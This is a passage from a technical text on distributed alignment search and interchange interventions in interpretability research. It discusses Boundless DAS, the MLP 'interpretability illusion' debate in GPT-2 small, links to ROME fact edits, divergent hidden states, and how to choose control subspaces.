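With DAS, a researcher who doesn't know the right k has to train a new subspace for each value. Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues proposed, learns k along with the directions. It trains a full rotation of the hidden state and a boundary b, and swaps the rotated coordinates before the boundary. A hard boundary would have no useful gradient, so each coordinate i gets a weight between 0 and 1. For a single variable, this weight is essentially

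m_i = 1 / (1 + exp((i − b)/β)).

The new value of coordinate i is m_i times the source's value plus (1 − m_i) times the base's. If b = 10 and β = 2, coordinate 8 gets a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 12 a weight of 0.27, so changing b slightly changes the output, and gradient descent can adjust b. Training gradually lowers β, and at β = 0.1 the two weights are practically 1 and 0. For the final test, the method rounds all weights to 0 or 1, which turns the soft swap into an ordinary subspace swap.

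Alpaca answered 85% of prompts correctly on the price task. Wu and colleagues tested four hypotheses about the variables it computes. The table gives the highest accuracy they found across the layers and token positions they searched.

| Hypothesised variable | Random rotation | Trained rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Above the lower limit | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Above the lower limit, and below the upper limit | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
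| Midpoint of the range | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The range itself | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

The two hypotheses about limits did much better than the others. In successful runs, each variable took up 5% to 10% of the hidden state, or roughly 200 to 400 of its 4,096 dimensions.

The transfer tests are stronger evidence than the table, which reports the best of many layers, positions and random starts. A rotation trained only on prompts with the range $5.49 to $8.49 reached 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on the range $2.51 to $5.51. A rotation trained on "Yes" and "No" still reached 0.83 when the model had to answer "True" or "False". In an untrained model of the same size, the search reached at most 0.69, compared with 0.66 for always giving the most frequent answer, and accuracy fell to zero in every transfer test. That model even had subspaces that shifted probability to the words "dog" and "give".

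### A direction that beats the full swap

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction encoding name position in GPT-2 small's residual stream after layer 8. They trained the direction to increase the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one when the two names came in the same order in both prompts, and to reduce it when the order differed. They then tested the direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, which matters because they found that training on only a few names could lead to overfitting.

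| Swapped part | Fractional logit difference decrease | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Part the Name Mover heads can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Part they cannot read | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Swapping along one trained direction flipped 20 percentage points more predictions than swapping all 768 dimensions. There is good evidence that the model uses most of this direction. It separates prompts by the order of the names, the S-Inhibition heads write to it, and the part that the three Name Mover heads can read has 91% of its length, compared with about 50% for a random direction. But it is not obvious why the smaller swap should have more effect if the direction held only the model's own variable and the full swap also copied that variable.

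### Why training can find a stronger lever

A short calculation for a linear output shows how this can happen. It is not an explanation that Makelov and colleagues give. Suppose that r is the readout direction for the change the researcher wants and that two inputs differ by d. Training then looks for the unit vector u that maximises (r·u)(u·d). Any part of u outside the plane of r and d contributes nothing to either factor, so the best u lies in that plane. If θ is the angle between r and d, and φ the angle from r to u, then

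(r·u)(u·d) = |r||d| cos φ cos(θ − φ) = |r||d| [cos θ + cos(θ − 2φ)] / 2.

Only the last cosine depends on u, and it reaches its maximum of 1 at φ = θ/2. The best direction therefore bisects the angle between r and d, and its effect is

(r·d + |r||d|) / 2.

Since r·d is at most |r||d|, this is at least the full swap's effect, r·d. The two are equal only if r and d point the same way.

In the earlier three-dimensional example, with d = (−1, 4, 7) and r = (1, 0, 1), the full swap raised the output by 6. A swap along the direction that bisects the angle between d and r, about (0.33, 0.28, 0.90), raises it by 8.7.

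With many pairs, incidental differences between the inputs average out. If r is the same for every pair and all swaps go from one class to the other, the direction with the largest average effect bisects the angle between r and the mean difference Δ. The state moves along Δ when the variable changes, and the output responds to movement along r, but the direction between them need not represent a variable that the network uses. If r and d are at right angles, the full swap has no effect, but a swap along the bisecting direction still changes the output by |r||d|/2. This is roughly the case for the MLP direction in GPT-2 small.

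The usual losses encourage this overshoot. The term −log p(y) keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, even after the swap has matched the effect of swapping the whole state, and a loss based on a logit difference also keeps rewarding a larger effect. For prompts that differ only in the variable, a researcher could instead train the swap to reproduce the full swap's output. With a linear output, the readout direction would then have zero loss, while the bisecting direction would generally have a positive loss because it overshoots.

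The linear calculation doesn't fit the GPT-2 results closely. The trained direction is 39 degrees from the gradient of the Name Movers' attention scores. If that gradient were r and the trained direction were the exact bisector, its effect would be 2.8 times that of the full swap, but the measured decrease in logit difference is only 1.14 times the full swap's. However, the gradient covers only three heads, and an effect this large may not be linear. The calculation proves that training can select a direction with a stronger effect than the model's own variable, but it doesn't prove that this explains the GPT-2 results.

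### One direction for relying on the context

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024), the variable is whether a language model answers from the text in its prompt or from what it learned in training. A prompt might state that the capital of France is London, ask for the capital, and tell the model either to use the statement or to ignore it. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow such instructions. They then took pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction and trained a single direction so that, after a swap, the model would give the source prompt's answer.

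A subspace that carries "London" itself would also succeed in this design, because the predicted output is always the source's answer. Minder and colleagues reduced this risk by swapping after layer 16. Patching the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the model between the two kinds of answer, but the answer from the text became probable only after layer 24.

A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers removed the instruction from the prompt and set the component along the direction to a constant, 6 to make the model use the text and −6 to make it ignore the text. Because these values were the same for every question, they couldn't contain the answer to any of them. The researchers counted a question as correct only if the model gave the right answer in both modes. By this measure, the model scored 83%, compared with 95% with written instructions and no intervention.

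The direction also worked in related models that weren't used to train it. In the instruction-tuned model, without fine-tuning or examples in the prompt, fixing the component gave 73%, far more than written instructions did. In the base model, it worked well with ten worked examples in the prompt but gave 0% without them. It had comparatively little effect in a fine-tuned version of the base model. Separate directions trained for Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B gave similar results.

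Across the versions of Llama, models that performed the task better had hidden states that were further apart along the direction under the two instructions, with a correlation of 0.908. Some separation is expected in the model used for training, because a swap has no effect without it. Separation in the other models is better evidence that they use the direction. It is less certain what the direction represents. It may mainly control copying, because fine-tuning and the intervention both worked better when the model could copy the answer from the text than when it had to reason from it.

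### When the map need not be linear

Geiger and colleagues noted that DAS would also work with any invertible, differentiable map φ in place of the rotation. The researcher computes φ(h_base) and φ(h_source), copies the chosen coordinates of φ(h_source) into φ(h_base), and applies φ⁻¹ to the result. This could find variables that a network stores non-linearly, which swapping a linear subspace may miss.

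Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on φ, the method can align any algorithm for a task with any network that performs the task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always give different hidden states, in every layer.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
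- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for modern networks, and they prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, because a narrow final layer may be unable to make every word in a large vocabulary the top choice.

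The proof uses φ as a lookup table. Because every input has its own hidden state, φ can put the value of the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and the identity of the input in the others. After a swap, the coordinates contain the source's value and the base's identity, which together determine the algorithm's output. φ⁻¹ can then map these coordinates to any hidden state that makes the network produce that output, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The map itself therefore carries out the algorithm, and the later layers only have to turn the chosen state into an answer.

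The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training could find one, using reversible neural networks as φ. On the equality task, linear maps worked well in the first layer and much less well in the third, as in the original DAS experiments. Non-linear maps were almost perfectly accurate in all three layers, and their accuracy exceeded 80% in a network with random weights. Training failed for the algorithm whose hypothesised variable was the identity of the first object, with accuracy near 50% for all the maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible networks.

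They then turned to the name task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised variable was whether the repeated name came first or second. An eight-layer non-linear map gave nearly perfect accuracy in the largest model at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. It gave perfect accuracy in random models of every size. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so it doesn't cover the random models or the early stages of training. A trained map can therefore supply an algorithm that the network lacks.

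### What a linear restriction buys

A linear swap produces the sum of a vector that depends only on the base and a vector that depends only on the source, so it can't use a lookup table. If the right output depends on a particular combination of base and source, the network's later layers have to compute it. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training at about the same time as the model's own performance. This makes a linear result more informative about the network, although Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formalize this intuition. They also found that linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so these maps too may learn part of the task.

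Allowing only linear maps can miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly. In the third layer of the equality network, for example, a linear swap fails and a non-linear one succeeds. The network may store the variable there in a non-linear form, or the non-linear map φ may reconstruct it from whatever information about the input remains. Swap accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is reason to believe that the network represents the variable linearly. Otherwise, they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, a problem that earlier debates about non-linear probes also left unsolved.

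Testing on new content is a partial check of whether a network uses a trained subspace. When training and testing used different sets of names, the non-linear maps failed on the new names, which suggests that they had memorised facts about the old ones. Tests on new pairs of familiar names had not revealed this problem. The trained direction in GPT-2 small worked on new content, but the subspaces in the untrained copy of Alpaca's architecture did not. Success on new content rules out memorisation, but it doesn't prove that the network uses a direction, since a direction the network doesn't normally use can also generalise if changing it strongly affects the output.

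### What the method requires

DAS needs more preparation than a difference of class means, which requires only labelled examples. The researcher must build pairs of prompts for which the hypothesis predicts a definite output, and the model must already be good at the task. Wu and colleagues left out price ranges narrower than $2.50 or wider than $7.50 because Alpaca made too many mistakes on them. Minder and colleagues trained their direction only on questions that the model answered correctly under both instructions.

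Each training step also takes more computation than collecting hidden states. It runs the network on the source up to the chosen layer and on the base through to the output, then backpropagates from the output to that layer. A single direction in Alpaca has only 4,096 trained parameters, but the full rotation in Boundless DAS has 16.8 million. Each layer and token position of interest requires a separate search. For BERT, Geiger and colleagues examined only one token position because a rotation covering all of them would have been too large.

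The more fundamental limitation is that the researcher has to name the variable in advance. If the search fails, the network may still use a different variable, or store the right one elsewhere. Another algorithm might have done equally well even when the search succeeds.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this second problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested two different algorithms and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' variables to neurons with perfect swap accuracy, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of perfect matches across networks rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of all the networks had exactly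 one.

These experiments matched variables to groups of neurons instead of trained subspaces. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer perfect matches, so the ambiguity could be smaller in a large model that performs many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues point out that there is no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to test. For example, the researchers who studied Alpaca proposed the four hypotheses themselves. Their results are good evidence that checking the limits describes Alpaca better than computing a midpoint does, but they can't rule out an algorithm that nobody proposed.

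## When a swap works through directions the model does not use

A trained subspace can pass the swap test even if the network doesn't use it. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction inside an MLP of GPT-2 small and called it an interpretability illusion. Some of DAS's developers disagreed, and it is still unclear what a successful swap proves.

### Disconnected and dormant directions

Changing the hidden state along a causally disconnected direction never changes the output. Swapping in values from real inputs along a dormant direction hardly changes the output, but some other value would change it substantially.

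Let n be a disconnected unit vector along which the base and source differ by δ. Let m be a dormant unit vector, at right angles to n, along which they do not differ at all, and let ρ be the change in the output per unit step along m. A swap along either one alone has no effect, and neither does swapping both together. For the direction halfway between them, u = (n + m)/√2, however, the earlier calculation for trained swaps gives

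Δy = ρδ/2.

The inputs differ along u only because they differ along n, but moving the state along u also moves it along m. The swap adds δ/2 to the component along m, giving it a value that no real input produces.

No other mixture of n and m has a larger effect, so if training finds a direction of this kind, its disconnected and dormant parts should be about equally long.

### A toy network with many right answers

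To illustrate the problem, Makelov and colleagues use a network that copies a number x to its output. The hidden state is (x, 0, x) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. The first neuron is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The table shows swaps along four directions, each scaled to length 1.

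| Direction | Hidden state after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (1, 0, 1) | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (0, 2, 1) | (1, 1.6, 1.8) | 5 |

All four swaps turn the base's output into the source's for any pair of inputs. For (1, 1, 0), for example, r·u is √2 and u·d is (x′ − x)/√2, so their product is x′ − x. More generally, a direction (a, b, c) works whenever 2ab + 2bc + ac = a² + b², which has infinitely many solutions. All of these directions give the same output after the swap, so testing more pairs would not distinguish them.

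Whether (0, 0, 1) looks like the right direction depends on the choice of axes. It does when the axes are the neurons, because the third neuron visibly carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues rotate the axes to (1, 1, 0), (−1, 1, −2) and (−1, 1, 1), again scaled to length 1. The second of these axes is disconnected, meaning the output does not depend on it, and the third is dormant, meaning the hidden states never vary along it. The first axis, (1, 1, 0), therefore carries the whole signal, and (0, 0, 1) is a mixture of the other two.

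A transformer's architecture gives a reason to prefer some axes over others. Suppose that the first two neurons belong to an MLP and the third is the residual connection that bypasses it. Swapping both MLP neurons gives the state (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, so the MLP as a whole does not carry x to the output. Yet swapping only along (1, 1, 0), a direction inside the MLP, transfers x completely. The rotation that makes this direction look natural would have to mix MLP activations with those of the residual connection. Makelov and colleagues argue against such mixing because attention heads and MLPs appear to do different kinds of work, but they acknowledge that this is an assumption about the right units of explanation.

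### A direction inside an MLP of GPT-2 small

The MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small is in the same situation as the first two neurons. It lies between the S-Inhibition heads, which write the name-position signal, and the Name Mover heads, which use it, but the signal can bypass the MLP through the residual stream. Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from this MLP.

The MLP has 3,072 neuron activations, which a matrix W_out converts into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. The null space of W_out, the set of directions that it maps to zero, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions. These directions are exactly disconnected, because the activations affect the output only through W_out. The directions at right angles to the null space make up the row space, and any direction can be split into a null-space part and a row-space part.

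The row-space test repeats the swap using only the row-space part of the direction, which is the part that W_out uses. If the direction works because the inputs differ along this part, the effect should survive, but most of it should disappear if the difference comes mainly from the null space. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train a direction in the MLP's activations at the last token and tested it on new names and sentence templates.

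| Swapped part | Fractional logit difference decrease | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |

Swapping all 3,072 activations slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, but swapping along one direction in that space reduced it by almost half. The direction's null-space part has a length of about 0.65 and its row-space part about 0.75, close to the 0.71 that the theory predicts for each. For comparison, the direction trained in the residual stream kept most of its effect in a similar test.

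We can also roughly estimate how much each part of the vector contributes to the 46.7%. The code for the test rescales the row-space part to length 1, and a swap's effect is proportional to the square of the vector's length. At its original length of 0.75, the row-space part would account for only 0.75² × 13.5%, or about 8 percentage points. If the effects are roughly linear, the other 39 points come from differences along the null-space part. The prompts would have to differ about six times as much along the null-space part as along the row-space part. This fits the plots in the paper, where the null-space part separates the two name orders much more clearly.

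The swap also changed the MLP's output along the gradient of the Name Movers' attention scores. This output normally barely depended on the order of the names, but after the swap it depended strongly on the order, with the opposite sign.

Adding dimensions did not remove the problem. Swapping a 100-dimensional subspace in the same MLP gave a decrease of 62% and flipped 13% of predictions. The researchers then split each basis vector into its parts in the null space and row space of W_out, and swapped the 200-dimensional subspace that these parts span. This stopped differences along the null space from moving the state along the row space, and the figures fell to 17% and 2%. A similar split of a 100-dimensional subspace in the residual stream, using one Name Mover's query matrix instead of W_out, hardly changed the results. The decrease went from 190% to 200%, and the share of flipped predictions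 went from 89% to 86%.

### Why such directions should be common

Makelov and colleagues expect to find a direction like this in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. Suppose that the components use a direction v. Two things must then exist among the MLP's activations:

- A direction that would write v into the residual stream. W_out has full rank in GPT-2 small, so its pseudoinverse W_out⁺ gives such a direction, W_out⁺v.
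- A null-space direction along which the activations differ with the variable. The MLP's input contains the variable, and its nonlinearity mostly preserves the geometry. When the researchers compared dot products of differences between activations before the nonlinearity with those after it and a projection onto the null space, a straight line explained about 80% or more of the variance in every layer except the first.

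Neither condition requires the MLP to have learned anything about the task. To test this, the researchers gave an MLP random weights, scaled so that its output had the usual length, and trained a direction in its activations. They kept the real MLP in place and added only the change that the swap caused in the random one. Swapping along this direction lowered the logit difference more than swapping along the one in the real MLP. This is the strongest evidence that the original swap did not reveal something the MLP had learned.

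Another interpretation is that the MLP does represent name position, but in two directions whose effects cancel. This is mathematically possible because swaps along n + m and n − m have equal and opposite effects. Makelov and colleagues concede that whole attention heads can cancel each other, but they consider near-perfect cancellation inside an MLP unlikely. The cancellation would also have to occur in every MLP between the communicating components, whereas the circuits researchers have found usually involve only a few of a model's components.

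Tanyel and Ayvaz found that trained directions can have surprising effects outside MLPs too. They trained directions in the residual stream of language models with the usual DAS loss. At most of the sites they tested, swapping along the trained direction had more effect than swapping the whole state, including at sites where the whole-state swap had no significant effect. Most of the extra effect reached the output by changing later attention patterns. Makelov and colleagues had recommended searching the residual stream because it is less prone to illusions, but this result shows that searches there need checking too.

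### The link to editing facts

Swaps inside an MLP are closely related to ROME (Meng et al., 2022), a method for editing a model's output about the world. For example, ROME can make a model generate text that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It makes a rank-one edit to one layer, replacing W_out with W_out + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. This adds (b·h)a to the MLP's output whenever the activations are h.

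A swap along a unit vector v adds (v·(h_source − h_base)) W_out v to the same output. If a equals the added vector and b satisfies b·h_base = 1, the edit and the swap have exactly the same effect at that token. Every one-dimensional swap in an MLP therefore has a matching edit. The edit applies to every token instead of just one, but Makelov and colleagues found negligible differences between the resulting predictions.

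In the other direction, the match is approximate. For each ROME edit in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, they looked for a vector v, not necessarily of length 1, such that replacing h with h − (v·h)v had nearly the same effect. The solution has the form

v = αW_out⁺a + u,

where α is a constant and u lies in the null space. The term with a makes the MLP write the new answer. The null-space vector u has no effect of its own, but it can adjust v·h so that the intervention is strong on the same inputs as the edit. In layers 20 to 35 the two interventions were very similar. Without u, the intervention failed almost completely, achieving less than a thousandth of the largest possible rise in the probability of the new answer.

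An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This would explain an earlier finding by Hase and colleagues (2023) that rank-one edits work even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues object to inferring from a successful edit that the layer stored the original fact. They don't object to the edits, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

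They also trained swaps to change facts directly, using 40 pairs of facts from eight relations, such as the locations of landmarks. Swapping along the trained directions often changed the model's answer to the other fact's answer. Swapping along the row-space parts of those directions did not, and swapping the whole MLP had a negligible effect.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In their 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues agree that such directions are common in MLPs but reject the word "illusion". Hidden states vary along null-space directions as well as others, and Wu and colleagues see no reason why a faithful representation should avoid the null space. They think the swaps reveal facts about the network's geometry. They also make four specific objections.

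The row-space test rejects a sound direction. In the toy network, both sides accept (0, 0, 1) as a good answer, but it has a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a row-space part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). According to Wu and colleagues, swapping along the row-space part keeps only 20% of the effect, so the test would classify (0, 0, 1) as an illusion.

Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got an accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, but it failed in the MLP, where accuracy was 4%. This is a good defence of DAS when researchers use it with this accuracy measure.

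However, low accuracy does not show that a component does not contribute to the task. The same reply reports 0% accuracy for each attention head in layer 8 on its own, including heads 6 and 10, which are S-Inhibition heads. By this measure, neither head would look better than the MLP, and even together they scored below 20%.

In the fact experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce the other fact's answer and would probably not work for any other pair. The hypothesis it supports, that the model returns whatever answer the source gives, is also uninteresting. These are fair objections to the experiment as a test of DAS, which normally uses many training pairs and separate test pairs, but they do not affect the algebra linking swaps to edits or the comparison with ROME, which changes one fact at a time.

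**Separation along a direction is only correlational evidence.** Makelov and colleagues used plots of the hidden states to argue that the null-space part of their direction drives the effect. Wu and colleagues reply that activations can correlate strongly with a concept and still have little effect on the output. This is true, but the argument also relies on swaps along the separate parts, which are interventions.

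### Two versions of the row-space test

The disagreement over the toy network depends on the length of the vector used in the swap. The output weights have a one-dimensional row space, the line through (0, 2, 1). The row-space part of any direction lies on this line, and only its length varies. For (0, 0, 1), this part has a squared length of 0.2. The vector appears twice in the swap formula, so swapping along this part without rescaling it has 0.2 times the effect of swapping along a unit vector in the same direction. With inputs 1 and 5, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

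For (1, 1, 0), the row-space part has a squared length of 0.4, and the output is 2.6. The table shows how much of the original effect remains with and without rescaling.

| Direction | Row-space part at its original length | Row-space part rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 20% | 100% |
| (1, 1, 0) | 40% | 100% |
| (1, 0, 1) | 10% | 100% |
| (0, 2, 1) | 100% | 100% |

Wu and colleagues kept the parts at their original length, whereas the code of Makelov and colleagues rescales them. Rescaling removes the apparent illusion, because every row-space part becomes the same unit vector, which has the full effect. The toy network therefore doesn't show that the test as Makelov and colleagues ran it would reject a sound direction. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling, but say incorrectly in a footnote that it would make the apparent illusion even larger.

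The test also fails to identify the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, (0, 0, 1), in the network they built to explain the problem. Their own example of an illusion, (1, 1, 0), passes their version of the test. The version without rescaling is worse, since it gives (1, 1, 0) a better score than (0, 0, 1).

In GPT-2 small the test is more informative, because the row space of W_out has 768 dimensions and different directions have different row-space parts. Rescaling doesn't change the conclusion there either. The row-space part gave 13.5% with rescaling and would have given about 8% without it, compared with 46.7% for the whole direction. The strongest evidence against the MLP direction comes from two results that don't depend on the row-space test. Swapping the whole MLP did not move the output towards the wrong name, and a random MLP contained an equally effective direction.

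Wu and colleagues add that the toy network has several correct descriptions. In one, the axes are (1, 1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the output is x − x + x, so two directions each carry a copy of the input and a third cancels one of the copies. This description is as good as any other for the toy network, but for GPT-2 it amounts to the cancellation hypothesis, which the experiment with random weights makes unattractive.

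### Hidden states that no input produces

Later work has moved from the null space to the broader question of whether a swap produces a hidden state that the network could reach on its own. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines a divergent state as one that lies outside the natural distribution for the intervention's target class. One example is the state produced by a swap that activates a dormant direction.

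Divergence is hard to avoid. If hidden states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, a swap that combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes without this problem are boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. They also measured divergence in language models for three methods: adding a mean difference, reconstructing states with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping with Boundless DAS. In each case, the altered states were further from the natural ones than a comparable natural sample was.

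Divergence can be harmless when the unnatural part of a state doesn't affect what later layers compute. Grant and colleagues extend this idea from the null space of one matrix to the behavioural null space of all the remaining layers, meaning changes that leave the output the same for every state in a chosen set. They stress that whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being made. For example, a change may leave a layer's total output intact but alter what individual neurons contribute to it.

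In the toy network, the natural state for an output of 5 is (5, 0, 5), and each swapped state in the first table differs from it only by a vector that the output weights ignore. All four swaps are therefore harmless to the claim that the hidden layer carries x, but not to the claim that a particular neuron carries it. A swapped state's distance from the natural states does not determine whether the swap is harmless either. The state (1, 0, 5), which comes from the swap along (0, 0, 1), is further from the line of natural states than (3, 2, 1) is.

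Divergence is misleading when it changes the output through a mechanism that natural inputs don't use. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The network assigns an input to class A if any unit is active and to class B otherwise. In natural examples of class A, only the first or second unit is active. Adding the mean difference between the classes to one class B state switches the answer to A, but only because it activates the third unit. The intervention produces the intended answer but gives no evidence about how the network normally recognises class A.

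They report that the effect disappears if they first project the altered state onto the natural class A states and the averages of those states. This is less conclusive than it sounds. In the example, the projection gives the midpoint of two class A states, and the network assigns that midpoint to B. The projection also removes the effect for the other class B state, even though the same mean difference had worked there by activating the first unit, a route that class A inputs use.

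A divergent state can also look harmless in one context and change the behaviour in another. In an extended version of the network, a later layer adds a number from the context and can choose a third class, C. With the altered state, the network chooses A when this number is below 0.75 and C when it is above. With natural states, it chooses C only when the number exceeds 1.25. An experiment that used only context values below 0.75 would not reveal this difference.

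More flexible maps raise the same problem of interpretation. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that maps more expressive than rotations had strong effects on held-out data across the layers of Pythia-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, while rotations did much worse. The paper notes that this gap does not by itself show that the maps exploit spurious pathways, since networks may use representations too complicated for a rotation to capture.

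### Training swaps to stay close to natural states

Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to DAS, called the counterfactual latent loss. If a swap is meant to give one variable its source value and leave the others at their base values, the researcher finds natural inputs with that combination of values and averages their hidden states. The penalty grows with the distance and the angle between the swapped state and this average. In the toy network, it would favour (1, 0, 1), the only direction of the four that turns the base state into the natural state (5, 0, 5).

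They first added the penalty to Boundless DAS on Alpaca's price-range task. They measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, the average distance the points in one set must move to match another set. A small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

A second set of experiments used artificial hidden states with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise, which a small network sorted into ten classes. Training on the penalty alone, applied only within the subspaces for the two variables, gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. Both methods had accuracy above 99%. When the researchers trained on one group of classes and tested on another with different spacing, the penalty gave higher accuracy than ordinary DAS.

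Across 30 training runs, divergence explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes. But a 0.025 reduction in distance, as in the previous experiment, corresponds to an accuracy gain of less than one percentage point. The runs also used different losses, so other differences between the losses could account for part of the relationship.

Grant and colleagues found that a swap can often stay closer to natural states without losing accuracy. They did not test whether the penalty would have prevented the MLP result in GPT-2, and they caution that less divergence does not guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. The penalty also needs natural examples with the right combination of values. These were rare in the price-range data, so the researchers had to generate one for each swap.

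### Checks on a trained direction

No single check separates the directions a model uses from those it doesn't, but several can expose the problems described here:

- Swap the whole component that contains the direction. If this does nothing while the trained direction has a large effect, the component probably doesn't carry the variable, although it could contain representations that cancel.
- In an MLP, swap along the row-space part, and say whether its length was rescaled. Alternatively, swap the null-space and row-space parts together as a two-dimensional subspace, which prevents differences along one part from moving the state along the other.
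- Repeat the search with random weights in the component. An equally effective direction there means that the original result does not depend on what the component learned.
- Find out which components write to the direction on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues did this for the trained direction in GPT-2's residual stream by comparing what every head and MLP wrote along it for the two name orders.
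- Compare the swapped states with natural states of the intended class. Grant and colleagues suggest finding the nearest natural states, fitting a few principal components to them, and isolating the part of the swapped state that these components miss. If adding that part to many other natural states changes the output, they classify the divergence as harmful. They also suggest checking whether a swap activates ReLU units that are silent on natural inputs of that class.
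- Test many contexts and every pair of inputs in both directions. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) links two inputs only if the swap succeeds both ways, then looks for groups in which nearly all the inputs are linked. This separates inputs that the hypothesis explains well from those it does not. It cannot decide between mechanisms that give the same outputs, and all four directions in the toy network would pass.

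## How many dimensions to swap, and what to compare the result with

A subspace with too few dimensions misses part of the variable, and a subspace with too many dimensions also copies other information from the source prompt. In the addition example, the base is 17 + 25, the source is 30 + 47, and the variable is whether a 1 is carried. If the subspace is too small, the answer stays at 42. If it holds only the carry, the answer becomes 32. If it is too large, the answer can change to 77, the sum in the source prompt. The share of answers equal to 32 should therefore rise and then fall as the number of dimensions increases.

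Many experiments can't detect when a subspace is too large, because a swap counts as successful if the model gives the source prompt's answer. The success rate can therefore keep rising as more dimensions are swapped, until the whole hidden state is replaced. Detecting an upper limit requires pairs like the one above, where the predicted answer is wrong for both prompts.

The number of dimensions needed also depends on how many pairs the researcher tests. For one pair of hidden states with difference d, swapping only the component along d reproduces the full swap, whether or not the network is linear. For n pairs, swapping within the span of their differences, which has at most n dimensions, reproduces all n full swaps. Finding that 8 dimensions are enough is therefore informative only if the same subspace works on many more than eight pairs, including new ones.

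### What a random subspace transfers

The usual control is a random subspace of the same rank. Suppose that the output is linear with readout direction r, the hidden state has D dimensions, and QQᵀ projects onto a random subspace of rank k. No direction is special, so the average of QQᵀ over all such subspaces is a multiple of the identity matrix, aI. The sum of the diagonal entries is k for every projection of rank k and aD for aI, so a = k/D. The average effect of the swap is

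E[r·QQᵀd] = (k/D)(r·d).

Swapping k = 8 random dimensions out of D = 4,096 transfers 0.2% of the full effect on average. If θ is the angle between r and d, and k is much smaller than D, the standard deviation across random subspaces is about √(k(1 + cos²θ)) / (D cos θ) of the full effect. When cos θ is 0.1, this is 0.7 percentage points, so a random swap can easily move the output slightly in the wrong direction.

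A random subspace is an easy control to beat because swapping it barely changes the hidden state. On average, the swap copies k/D of the squared length of d, so with eight dimensions the edit is about 4% as long as a full swap. A fitted eight-dimensional subspace that captures 40% of the squared length makes an edit 14 times as long as the random one. A random subspace would need about 1,640 dimensions to match that length, and it would then transfer 40% of a linear effect on average. If the fitted subspace also transfers 40%, the size of the edit could explain its whole advantage over eight random dimensions.

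### Stricter comparisons

| Comparison | What it tests or controls for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | The number of dimensions | The edit is much smaller |
| Subspace fitted to shuffled labels | What the method finds without the variable | The edit may still be smaller |
| Subspace fitted to another task | The fitting method | The prompts may hardly differ along it |
| Subspace matched for variance | The typical size of a swap | It may overlap with the fitted subspace |
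| Orthogonal complement | Whether the rest of the state carries the effect | It has far more dimensions |
| Full hidden state | What a swap of everything at this site does | A smaller swap can have more effect |

Shuffling the labels is a stricter control than drawing random directions because it keeps the fitting method's biases. For example, the difference between shuffled class means is pure sampling error, which is largest along high-variance directions, so it also produces large edits. For a trained subspace, the researcher can shuffle the target outputs among the training pairs and use the training accuracy to measure how much the search can memorise.

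### A control chosen for its variance

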